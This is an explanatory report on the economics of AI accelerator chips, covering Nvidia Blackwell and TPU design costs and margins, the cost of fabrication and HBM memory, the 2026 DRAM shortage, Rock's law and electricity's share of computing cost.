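Blackwell's budget is about 170 times the start-up's, yet at 10,000 units the start-up's chip has 20 times Blackwell's design cost per operation. The start-up would have to sell about 200,000 units to match Blackwell's figure. Large cloud companies can reach that volume. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by February 2026, so even a budget of $542 million would come to less than $400 per chip.

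Failed projects raise the average design cost per successful chip. Tesla disbanded the team behind the D1 in 2025, and Microsoft's first AI chip, Maia 100, never ran AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). If only half of a company's designs reach mass production, sales of each successful one have to cover two design budgets on average.

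By Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers had spent about $137 billion on Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, so a $10 billion budget was 7% of sales. Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the Blackwell estimate. In the quarter to October 2026, the company reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion, or 8% of its $115.8 billion revenue. Those expenses include sales and administration as well as research and development for every product, so design alone took less than 8%. The share was down from 10% a year earlier because revenue had doubled while expenses had grown by 57%.

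### How the margin pays for design

A B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, which leaves Nvidia $23,600 to $33,600 per chip. At that margin, Nvidia recovers a $10 billion budget with the first 300,000 to 425,000 chips, and most of what it earns after that is profit. Shipping that many chips takes five to seven weeks at the average pace of Blackwell's first four quarters.

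Epoch AI notes that the real gap is probably smaller, because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in larger assemblies. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, and about 67% of revenue remained after operating expenses. In the worked example, R is $22,000 of a $30,000 price, or 73%.

For the chips Google designs for itself, Broadcom does the physical design and deals with TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom keeps a margin of around 60%. Analysts had suggested 45% to 50%, but Broadcom's chief executive rejected that range. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, and Amazon's design partners reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from Google's chips.

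The table compares these chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The B200's speed is Tom's Hardware's approximate figure for Blackwell.

| Chip | Production cost | Price to the owner | Margin | 8-bit operations per second | Production cost per 10¹⁵ op/s | Price per 10¹⁵ op/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $6,400 | $30,000–40,000 | 79–84% | 5 × 10¹⁵ | $1,280 | $6,000–8,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | about 58% | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | $1,000–1,190 | $2,600 |
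| Amazon Trainium2 | – | about $4,000 | – | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | – | about $3,100 |

For the same speed, the B200 costs 7% to 28% more to produce than the TPU v7, but its price is two to three times as high. Almost all of the price difference is therefore margin rather than production cost. The comparison slightly overstates Google's advantage because it leaves out what Google pays its own chip architects. The advantage also shrinks once servers, buildings and electricity are included. The TPU v7 chip costs 60% to 70% less than a B200, but by Google's own account, owning a TPU v7 costs only 44% less than owning a GB200 server.

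### A lower margin cuts prices once

If production cost is F and the margin is m, the price is F / (1 − m). At a margin of 80%, the price is five times the production cost. A fall to Broadcom's 60% would halve the price, equal to about two and a half years of progress at the 33% annual rate Epoch AI found for 2006 to 2021.

The price cannot keep falling this way. To recover just its production and design costs on a B200, a company has to charge about $8,400, a margin of 24%. At a lower price, it cannot pay for the next generation. Cutting the margin from 80% to 24% would lower the price by a factor of 3.8, and after that the price could fall only as fast as production and design costs. The cost of an operation would fall by less, because buyers also pay for servers, buildings and electricity. In the worked example, removing all of the seller's remaining profit lowers the total from 42 cents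 to 28 cents.

A change in margin can therefore distort a fitted trend. Suppose that chips improve by 20% a year per dollar of production cost, while the margin falls from 80% to 24% over ten years. Price-performance would then grow 37% a year. Someone who extrapolated that rate would expect a 23-fold gain over the following decade, but would get a sixfold one. A rising margin hides part of the fall in production cost.

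Custom AI chips are putting some pressure on Nvidia's margin. Their shipments are on course to grow 45% in 2026, compared with 16% for chips sold on the open market, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of Nvidia's profit may simply move to Broadcom and Marvell, which together have about 95% of the business of helping cloud companies design their own chips.

Nvidia has told investors to expect a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter after October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If its costs stayed the same, that would mean prices 10% to 13% lower. The same margin would also result if prices held steady and costs rose by 11% to 15%, which is plausible while memory is scarce. A forecaster would therefore need to look at the price itself to tell whether a falling margin reflects a price cut.

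### Where the H100's extra speed came from

The H100 succeeded the A100 after about three years and was 3.2 times as fast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide this gain into three factors:

**1.5 (transistor density) × 1.4 (clock speed) × 1.5 (operations per transistor per clock cycle) ≈ 3.2**

The first factor comes from manufacturing and the third from design. Clock speed depends on both manufacturing and design, and on how much heat the designer is willing to remove. Systems built with the H100 cost 1.5 times as much as those with the A100, and transistors per dollar stayed almost the same. The 2.1-fold gain in operations per dollar therefore came from clock speed and design (1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1).

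Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect little further improvement from clock speed, because heat has kept chips between 1 and 5 GHz since the mid-2000s. They think design has the most room for improvement. An H100 has about 80,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, which seems a lot for one addition or multiplication. They also expect highly specialised designs, which are too expensive for a small market, to pay off as the AI chip industry grows.

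Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give reasons for doubt. Nvidia has been refining these circuits for many years, and recent gains may have come from moving transistors between features, which has a limit. Google's TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100, designed separately for the same generation of manufacturing, ended up with nearly the same operations per transistor and per watt. That suggests both companies are close to the best available design, and the similar production costs of the TPU v7 and the B200 are consistent with this. They also worried that progress depended on so few companies that one bad generation could set the field back. This concern has weakened since 2023, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now use their own chips at large scale.

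If design keeps adding 50% every three years, they calculate, it will deliver a 6.5-fold gain in 15 years. Exact compounding gives 7.6-fold. Both figures imply growth of 13% to 14% a year, which is well under half the historical growth in price-performance, so design alone could not sustain the past trend.

Blackwell offers a rough test of this rate. Its module has two dies of about 800 mm² each, and the H100 has one of similar size from nearly the same process. At 16 bits the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, mostly because it uses twice as much silicon. Speed per area rose by about a quarter in two years, or 12% a year. That includes any gains in density and clock speed, so design contributed even less.

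### Gains that run out

A specialised chip is faster because its designer can leave out everything the task does not need, use the space for more arithmetic units, and arrange the memory so that data arrive when those units need them. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe the result as a one-time jump in performance. Further gains depend on the same manufacturing advances that improve any other chip.

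Thompson and Spanuth explain that the jump became attractive because general-purpose chips began improving more slowly. The performance per dollar of these chips grew 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10% a year after 2008. At 48%, they would take about six years to catch up with a specialised chip that starts ten times ahead, but at 10% they would take 24 years, long enough to repay the design cost many times. The rapid gains of AI chips are thus partly a result of this slowdown.

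Designers can specialise again by aiming at a narrower task, such as one type of AI model or even a single model, but each narrower chip has fewer potential buyers. If a chip is twice as fast as its predecessor and costs the same to design, but sells a tenth as many units, its design cost per operation is five times as high. It may also become useless when developers change their models. A new kind of model can also make another large gain possible, but the timing depends on AI research rather than chip design.

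Shorter number formats have a firmer limit. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number only two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as already widely used for both training and running models. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the speed of Microsoft's Maia 200 and triples that of Meta's MTIA 400. If each of the two halvings left after 4 bits doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, or about five years of growth at 33% a year. Even that gain assumes that AI models still work well with so little precision.

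Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which do not change the result. Skipping a fraction s of the multiplications raises speed by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Nvidia's scheme requires two zeros in every group of four numbers, so its limit is a factor of two. The A100 introduced it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use peak speeds that include it. With sparsity included, operations per transistor doubled from the previous chip, the V100, to the A100, but they barely changed without it. Including sparsity does not affect the later gain from the A100 to the H100, because both chips have it.

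More zeros would allow larger gains. Cerebras, which makes AI chips the size of a whole wafer, assumed in one projection that training could skip nine tenths of the operations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object that if this did not reduce ability, the human brain would have evolved to do the same. The analogy is weak evidence about silicon, but they are right that removing most of a model's connections may make it less capable.

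Memory limits the value of all three methods. Extra arithmetic units do not help if they must wait for data. According to *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a post on the technology blog Splitting Infinity, memory speed is the main driver of cost when a language model answers users. Shorter numbers help here too, because the chip has fewer bits to move. According to the post, one large step remains, placing small arithmetic units directly beside the memory cells, and decades of minor refinements will follow.

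### AI tools in chip design

AI can help by making chips cheaper to design or by making them better. For chips that sell in the millions, cheaper design has little effect on the cost of computation. If AI tools halved Blackwell's development budget, the cost of 10¹⁸ operations would fall by about 0.6 cents, from 42 cents. Halving the design budget for the start-up's 10,000 chips would save 13 cents on the same number of operations. Cheaper design would therefore mainly make small production runs affordable, and with them more specialised chips.

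AI tools could lower design costs, because software and verification make up 65% of IBS's estimate for a 2 nm chip, and both consist largely of writing and testing code. Shilov notes that IBS assumed traditional methods without AI tools. He expects the tools to cut time and cost significantly but gives no measured figure. Masks and trial wafers cost the same however the engineers work. AI tools also add computing costs, because they try many more versions of a design. An executive at the chip-design company Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering that spending was shifting from people to computation.

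Google's AI system for arranging the parts of a chip shortened the wires on a TPU by 6.2%, according to Splitting Infinity. Shorter wires save some time and energy, but the post's author could not find out how much faster the chip became. The author calls such improvements one-time gains. Google can use the system on each new TPU, but its 6% advantage over an engineer's layout won't grow unless the system improves.

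The same post argues that AI will not transform chip design because finding the best layout is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But engineers don't find the best layout either, and a tool only has to find a better one than they do. How much AI can improve chip designs depends on how far today's designs fall short of the best possible ones. The similarity between Google's and Nvidia's chips suggests that this gap is small for the current type of chip, but it is little evidence about types that nobody has tried.

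## Estimating fabrication cost

A forecaster can build up fabrication cost, F in the accounting identity, from the parts of a finished module:

**F = (n × C + M) / y + K + A**

Here n is the number of processor dies in the module, C the cost of one good die, M the cost of the memory, K the cost of packaging, and A the cost of auxiliary parts such as circuit boards and power supply. The packaging yield y is the share of assembled modules that work. Only the die and memory costs are divided by y, because those parts are lost when a module fails.

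### From a wafer to good dies

**Cost per good die = W / (N × Y)**

W is the price of a wafer, N is the number of dies that fit on it, and Y is the die yield. Engineers often estimate N as πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's usable diameter and A here is the area of a die. The second term accounts for the gaps that rectangular dies leave at the edge of a circular wafer.

The B200's dies are about 800 mm² each, close to the largest that chipmaking tools can print. Epoch AI assumes that 3 mm around the edge of a 300 mm wafer is unused, so d is 294 mm, and the formula gives 85 − 23 = 62 dies. At $17,000 per wafer and a yield of 60%, about 37 of the 62 dies are good, and each good die costs $457. That cost would be $685 at a yield of 40% and $392 at a yield of 70%.

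Large dies waste more of the wafer's edge and are more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random with density δ, the yield for a die of area A is e^(−Aδ), and a 60% yield at 800 mm² implies about one defect per 16 cm². A die half that size would then have a yield of 77% and cost $160. Four of these have the same area as the B200's two dies but cost $640 instead of $914. Nvidia still uses the largest dies, presumably because signals travel faster and with less energy within a die than between dies. A saving of $270 also matters little on a module that sells for at least $30,000.

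### The parts of a B200

Epoch AI divides the B200's production cost of about $6,400 into five parts. The figure below for auxiliary parts is the total minus the other four.

| Component | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Auxiliary parts | $500 | 8% |

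Few of the inputs are public, so Epoch AI gave each one a plausible range, drew many random combinations of values, and calculated the total cost for each combination. It assumed that memory cost $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15.

Packaging was harder to estimate. TSMC's CoWoS method joins the dies and memory stacks on a layer of fine wiring made on a wafer. Epoch AI took TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, assigned 70% to 85% of it to CoWoS, and gave Nvidia a share based on its 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity. It raised that share by up to 30% because Nvidia's modules are unusually complex, then divided the result by the number of Blackwell modules. In separate work, Epoch AI prices a CoWoS wafer at $17,000. Each wafer would have to yield about 15 good modules to match the estimate of $1,100 per module. This is plausible because the dies and memory of one module cover roughly 2,600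 mm², and fewer than 20 squares of that size fit on a wafer.

Packaging losses are the most uncertain item. The dies and memory in a module cost $3,800, so a packaging yield of 80% adds $950 to the cost of each working module. Epoch AI's range for the loss, $420 to $1,700, corresponds to yields of 90% and 69%. Yields were low early in Blackwell's production and have since improved. If they reached the 95% to 99% of TSMC's older packaging method, a B200 would cost 12% to 15% less to produce. That gain could happen only once, because yield can't exceed 100%.

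Epoch AI estimates that the previous-generation H200, which has the H100's processor with more memory, costs $3,480 to produce. A B200 costs 1.8 times as much and does a little over twice as many 16-bit operations a second, so fabrication cost per operation fell by less than a fifth between the two.

### Memory takes a growing share

Epoch AI made similar estimates for all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and multiplied each by the number of chips produced. The ranges in brackets show how much each share changes when only that component's cost varies.

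| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Processor dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

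Memory accounts for almost two thirds of the $30 billion increase in spending. If memory's cost is wrong in one direction and all the other costs are wrong in the other, memory's share could be anywhere from 42% to 62% in early 2024 and from 54% to 73% in late 2025, so the ranges overlap. The rise in share is probably more reliable than the share at either date, because an error in a component's assumed price would affect both. Memory's share for the B200 is lower, at 45%, only because the chip's parts list counts ruined memory as a packaging loss. Counting it as memory raises the share to about 57%.

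Designers have been adding memory faster than 16-bit speed. An H100 has 80 GB, or 81 GB for every 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a B300 has 288 GB, or 115 GB for the same speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) found that the price of HBM per gigabyte also rose, by 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to manufacture and package. Together, the two changes nearly doubled the cost of memory per 16-bit operation. Giving the B300 full credit for its speed on 4-bit numbers reduces the increase to about 30%.

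The extra memory is useful because a language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, point out that between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic but only 17 times as fast at moving data to and from memory.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced processor wafers. Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. Growth in AI can therefore cause a shortage of memory or packaging well before it has much effect on wafer prices.

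### Why transistors stopped getting cheaper

For most of the industry's history, the processor die was where costs fell fastest. The economist Kenneth Flamm explains the fall with a simple identity:

**Cost per transistor = cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor**

Until the mid-1990s, a new process node arrived about every three years and made the smallest features 30% narrower, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing a wafer cost more at each new node, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. With cost per area roughly constant and area per transistor halving every three years, a transistor became 21% cheaper each year. When nodes began arriving every two years, the rate rose to almost 30%. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) therefore gives the long-run decline as 20% to 30% a year.

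Both halves of this mechanism weakened. The industry last moved to larger wafers, of 300 mm, around 2002. It expected to use 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node in 2012 but never adopted them. Flamm read Intel's figures off a chart the company showed investors in 2015. Each quantity is given relative to its 2002 value, which is set to 1.

| Year | Node | Cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
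|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Cost per transistor fell 17% a year over the whole period, although silicon became 8% more expensive each year. Flamm found the table a little suspicious because area per transistor shrinks by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, which suggests that the figures came from a fitted trend rather than measurements. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which bought their chips from foundries, all complained that costs had stopped falling, or nearly so, at around the 20 nm node. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node and stayed at 28 nm for five years. Intel's nodes also began to arrive about four years apart. Even if each node still halved the area per transistor at constant cost per area, transistors would get only 16% cheaper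 a year at that pace.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders followed the trend into AI hardware by dividing the transistors in Nvidia's eight-GPU systems by the launch price in 2023 dollars.

| System | Launch | Price | GPU transistors | Transistors per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $183,000 | 169 billion | 0.9 million |
| A100 | 2020 | $226,000 | 432 billion | 1.9 million |
| H100 | 2023 | $349,000 | 640 billion | 1.8 million |

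Transistors per dollar doubled in the first three years and fell slightly in the next three. They took this as a sign that manufacturing progress had slowed, but warned that prices reflect demand and competition as well as cost. That warning deserves more weight than they gave it. At the die cost calculated above, the eight processors in an H100 system contain about $3,700 of finished silicon, or 1% of the system's price. Transistors per dollar would hardly have changed if the silicon had been free, so the table mainly reflects Nvidia's pricing and the system's other components.

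Dividing the number of transistors on a wafer by the wafer's price is a more direct test. The densities below are the theoretical ones Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list for TSMC, and the calculation ignores defects and wasted edges. TrendForce relays two conflicting reports of the price of a 3 nm wafer, one of around $20,000, which is close to Epoch AI's own estimate, and another of $25,000 to $27,000. Both reports give a price of roughly $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, the newest kind in volume production in 2026.

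| Node | Transistors per mm² | Wafer price | Transistors per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 171 million | $17,500 | 690 million |
| 3 nm, lower price | 223 million | $20,000 | 790 million |
| 3 nm, higher price | 223 million | $26,000 | 610 million |
| 2 nm | 245 million | $30,000 | 580 million |

On these figures, a 2 nm transistor costs about 20% more today than a 5 nm one. But CSET's 2020 estimate of $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer is about $21,000 in 2025 dollars, which makes the cost per transistor then about the same as at 2 nm now. The real cost of a leading-edge transistor has therefore been roughly flat for six years, whereas at the old rate of decline, 20% a year, it would have fallen by three quarters.

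The 2 nm density is a minimum, since TSMC had promised an improvement of "more than" 10%. The newer transistors also use less power. But real chips are much less dense than the theoretical maximum. The H100 averages about 100 million transistors per mm², compared with a maximum of 171 million for its family of nodes.

Wafer prices are unlikely to fall soon. TSMC has told customers to expect increases on its advanced nodes every year for four years from 2026, according to Wccftech. It reportedly plans to charge $45,000 a wafer for its next node, A16, though Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* calls the figure a rumour. At that price, A16 would need to fit 50% more transistors on each wafer than 2 nm does to keep the cost per transistor the same.

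Stacking transistors in layers would raise density without shrinking them, but it may not make them cheaper. Each layer needs its own processing steps, so cost rises with the number of layers, and each extra step could ruin the wafer.

Wafer prices matter less for AI chips than they would have twenty years ago. If the price of a wafer doubled and nothing else changed, a B200 would cost about $1,100 (18%) more to produce. Cheaper wafers could save at most the same amount.

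### Rock's law

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. In a comment on the forum post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, someone who works in the industry used it to argue against long extrapolations of computing progress. TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost $17 billion, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion a year. If factory costs double every four years while the economy grows 3% a year, a single factory will cost 1% of the world's annual output in 2047 and all of it by about 2080. At least one of these trends must change long before 2080.

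A factory's cost could double only about every 24 years, six times more slowly than now, if it were to stay a constant share of the economy. The commenter reasoned that if costlier factories had produced all the progress in operations per dollar, this slowdown would lengthen the doubling time for operations per dollar from 3.5 years to around 20.

The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. The commenter also cited a McKinsey estimate that factory costs rose 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, doubling every five and a half years. At that rate, a factory's cost would reach 1% of world output around 2062 and 100% around 2112.

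Another participant replied that newer factories also produce far more, so the factory cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. If money ran short, companies could build smaller factories and accept somewhat higher costs. This is a good answer to the claim that Rock's law makes chips expensive, because a factory's cost affects the price of a wafer only after it is divided by the factory's output. In CSET's model, wear on the factory and its equipment made up a quarter of the price of a 5 nm wafer. Doubling the factory cost per wafer would therefore raise the wafer's price by 25% and the cost of a B200 by about $280, or 4%.

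The first commenter replied that a factory built on a fiftieth of the budget would produce much less than a fiftieth as many chips. For example, the machines that print the finest patterns create extreme ultraviolet light by vaporising droplets of tin with a powerful laser, and a weaker laser would produce no light at all. In 2021 the Dutch company ASML sold 42 of these machines for about €150 million each, compared with €61 million for the older kind. By the commenter's figures, the newer machine also makes only 40% as many passes over wafers in a year, so each pass costs about six times as much in equipment. One such pass can replace several older ones, which offsets part of the difference, but output per euro does not rise automatically with each generation of tools.

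The main constraint on building a very large factory is finding enough customers to fill it, and the AI boom has delayed the point at which there would be too few. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would have paid for almost seven factories like Fab 18. But if costs keep doubling every four years, a leading factory will cost more than $500 billion in 2040, and few markets could support one. Rock's law is therefore a reason to expect new nodes to be introduced more slowly over the next few decades, though it explains little about costs in the next five years.

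### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary memory used in computers, so both come from the same production lines. S&P Global (2026) explained in January that DRAM for servers, PCs and phones ran short as manufacturers moved capacity to HBM. Demand for ordinary server memory was also growing. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* forecast an increase of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026.

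In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped had grown by only about 4%, so the average price had risen about 4.5-fold. It reached $1.90 per gigabit, nearly double the peak of the previous boom in 2018, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

Eight gigabits make a gigabyte, so ordinary DRAM now costs about $15 per gigabyte, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the far more complex HBM in a B200. HBM used to cost four to five times as much as server DRAM. Its price did not rise with DRAM's at first because manufacturers set it in annual contracts, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) describes. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM was cheaper than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm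 Counterpoint in GamesBeat. The shortage therefore raised AI buyers' costs during 2026 mainly through the ordinary memory in their servers.

That protection ends with the 2027 contracts. Analysts expect HBM prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027, and the bank UBS expects 79%, according to TrendForce (2026). Nvidia reportedly plans to raise its Blackwell and Rubin server prices by more than 15% early in 2027. The price of HBM4, the new generation that Rubin uses, is heading towards $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte.

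A 50% to 79% increase in memory prices would raise the production cost of a B200 by $1,800 to $2,900, including the cost of memory ruined in packaging. If Nvidia passed on exactly that amount, as a seller in a perfectly competitive market would, the worked example's cost of 42 cents per 10¹⁸ operations would rise by 1 to 2 cents. If Nvidia kept its margin at 80%, each extra dollar of production cost would add five dollars to the price, and the increase would be 6 to 9 cents. Ordinary memory in the servers would add more in either case.

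### Scarcity or a lasting rise in cost?

Scarcity must account for nearly all of the jump in ordinary DRAM prices, because making a gigabit did not become 4.5 times as expensive in a year. The difference went into the manufacturers' profits. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will have about $300 billion left over from DRAM in 2026 after paying their costs and investments, 65% more than in the whole previous decade.

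Past interruptions to the fall in memory prices have also ended. In Flamm's data, DRAM prices fell 43% a year in the early 1980s, only 17% a year in the early 1990s after a string of trade disputes, and 46% a year in the late 1990s. More recently, a constraint on CoWoS packaging eased. AI chip designers were using 98% of capacity at the end of 2024, but TSMC expanded quickly, and their share fell to 83% within about six months.

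Memory will probably take longer. Hwang (2026) reports that manufacturers are expanding as fast as the available cleanrooms allow, and building new ones takes years. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that price growth had slowed sharply, but that industry sources expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. Suppliers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond, though they benefit from that forecast because it encourages customers to sign long contracts. Up to 70% of capacity is now under such contracts, most of them for three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). The contracts may slow the next fall in prices, but they also make it safer for manufacturers to build the factories that would bring prices down.

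New factories won't reverse the longer-term slowdown in DRAM scaling behind the shortage. The capacity of DRAM chips used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, which began with the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years. Korean export prices for DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year over the next five years, well before the AI boom. More recently, Ma and Patterson found that the price of a common type of ordinary DRAM fell 46% between 2022 and 2025.

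HBM's price per gigabyte was already rising by about 16% a year before the shortage, and each generation has been harder to make than the last. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, started out about 20% more expensive than its predecessor. Months before the shortage began, TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) predicted a larger premium for HBM4. Prices do fall within a generation, as HBM3E's did in 2026, but designers keep moving to the next one. Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging after the shortage ends.

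A forecaster can therefore expect much of the 2026 increase in ordinary memory prices to disappear, perhaps around the end of the decade, without expecting HBM to become cheap. If HBM held its late-2025 price, fabrication cost would fall by less than half even if every other part of a module became free. A larger fall would require cheaper HBM, less memory per operation, or a substitute for HBM. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, as HBM is stacked. Stacked flash would hold about ten times as much as HBM, and flash capacity still doubles every three years. But flash wears out with repeated writing and responds slowly, so it could replace only part of the HBM in an AI chip.

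## Estimating running cost and electricity's share

Electricity is the main cost of running a chip once its owner has bought it. In the worked example, it accounted for about 4 cents of the 42-cent cost of 10¹⁸ operations. The identity gives electricity's cost per operation, but it is easier to calculate the cost per hour first because data centres buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

### What an hour of electricity costs

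**Electricity cost per chip-hour = chip power × server overhead × cooling overhead × average load × price per kilowatt-hour**

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating, roughly the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. Server overhead accounts for the general-purpose processors, network links and fans that support the chip. Cooling overhead, k in the identity, is the power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computers. Average load is the share of rated power that the equipment draws on average.

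Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the H100's electricity cost from its 700-watt rating. They doubled this to include the rest of the server, because Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 system draws up to 11.3 kW, of which the GPUs account for 5.6 kW. They then doubled it again for cooling and halved it for average load. That gives 1.4 kW, which costs about $0.10 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their estimate for the older A100 is rougher. The chip, its server and its cooling together draw perhaps 1 kW, which costs $0.10 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 10% of the chip's rent of $1 an hour.

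Two of the factors used for the H100 look wrong, but the errors nearly cancel. Cottier and colleagues put the cooling overhead at 1.1 for the largest data centre owners and 1.25 for others, far below the assumed 2. They also estimated that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average during training, rather than the assumed 50%, though the figure for Google's TPUs was 43%. With an overhead of 1.25 and a load of 75%, the H100 costs about $0.09 an hour to run.

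Doubling for the server and multiplying by 1.25 for cooling gives 2.5 watts at the building's connection for each watt of GPU power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* separately estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, which also implies 2.5 watts. That share is for a data centre at peak operation, so the average load still has to be applied separately.

The same method works for a chip in use in 2026. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

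| Step | H100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | H100, revised | B300, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 0.70 kW | 0.70 kW | 1.10 kW |
| Server overhead | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Cooling overhead | × 2 | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Average load | × 0.5 | × 0.75 | × 0.75 |
| Average draw | 1.40 kW | 1.31 kW | 2.06 kW |
| Price per kWh | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.060–0.088 |
| Cost per hour | $0.10 | $0.09 | $0.12–0.18 |

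At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the B300's electricity costs 3.4 to 5.0 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, close to the 4 cents in the worked example.

The electricity price is the least certain entry, because few data centres publish what they pay. The range in the table comes from *Terrestrial Data Center Energy Cost*, an unsigned online estimate for 2026. In its central case, the price peaks at about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour around 2028 and then declines. The range can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt data centre, in which the data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year. If 7% of that is energy, the owner pays about $600,000 a year for each megawatt of computing equipment, or 6.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour the equipment would use if it ran at full power all year.

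A working data centre can also waste power. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of the power goes to AI work and that failures and restarts take 10%. This waste doesn't change the hourly cost, but it raises the cost of each useful operation. If a tenth of the power is lost to failed work, the electricity for each successful operation costs 11% more.

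### Electricity's share of the total

Published estimates of electricity's share range from 2% to about 10%, largely because they divide the bill by different totals.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, made the narrowest comparison, between a chip's purchase price and the cost of the electricity it uses. An H100 drawing 700 watts for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip sold for $30,000 in August 2023. They left out the server and the cooling, which would raise both figures.

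Cottier and colleagues included servers and networks in the cost. On average, AI chips made up 44% of it, other server parts 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. For four models, they also added research staff's pay and the experiments before the final training run. Energy's share was then 2% to 6%, because staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total. The 9% figure is better for forecasting the cost of computation, since salaries are not part of the price of an operation.

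*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, a system built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost around $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. Spread over five years, the hardware costs $1.4 billion a year. At 75% load and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $138 million a year, or 9% of the combined cost.

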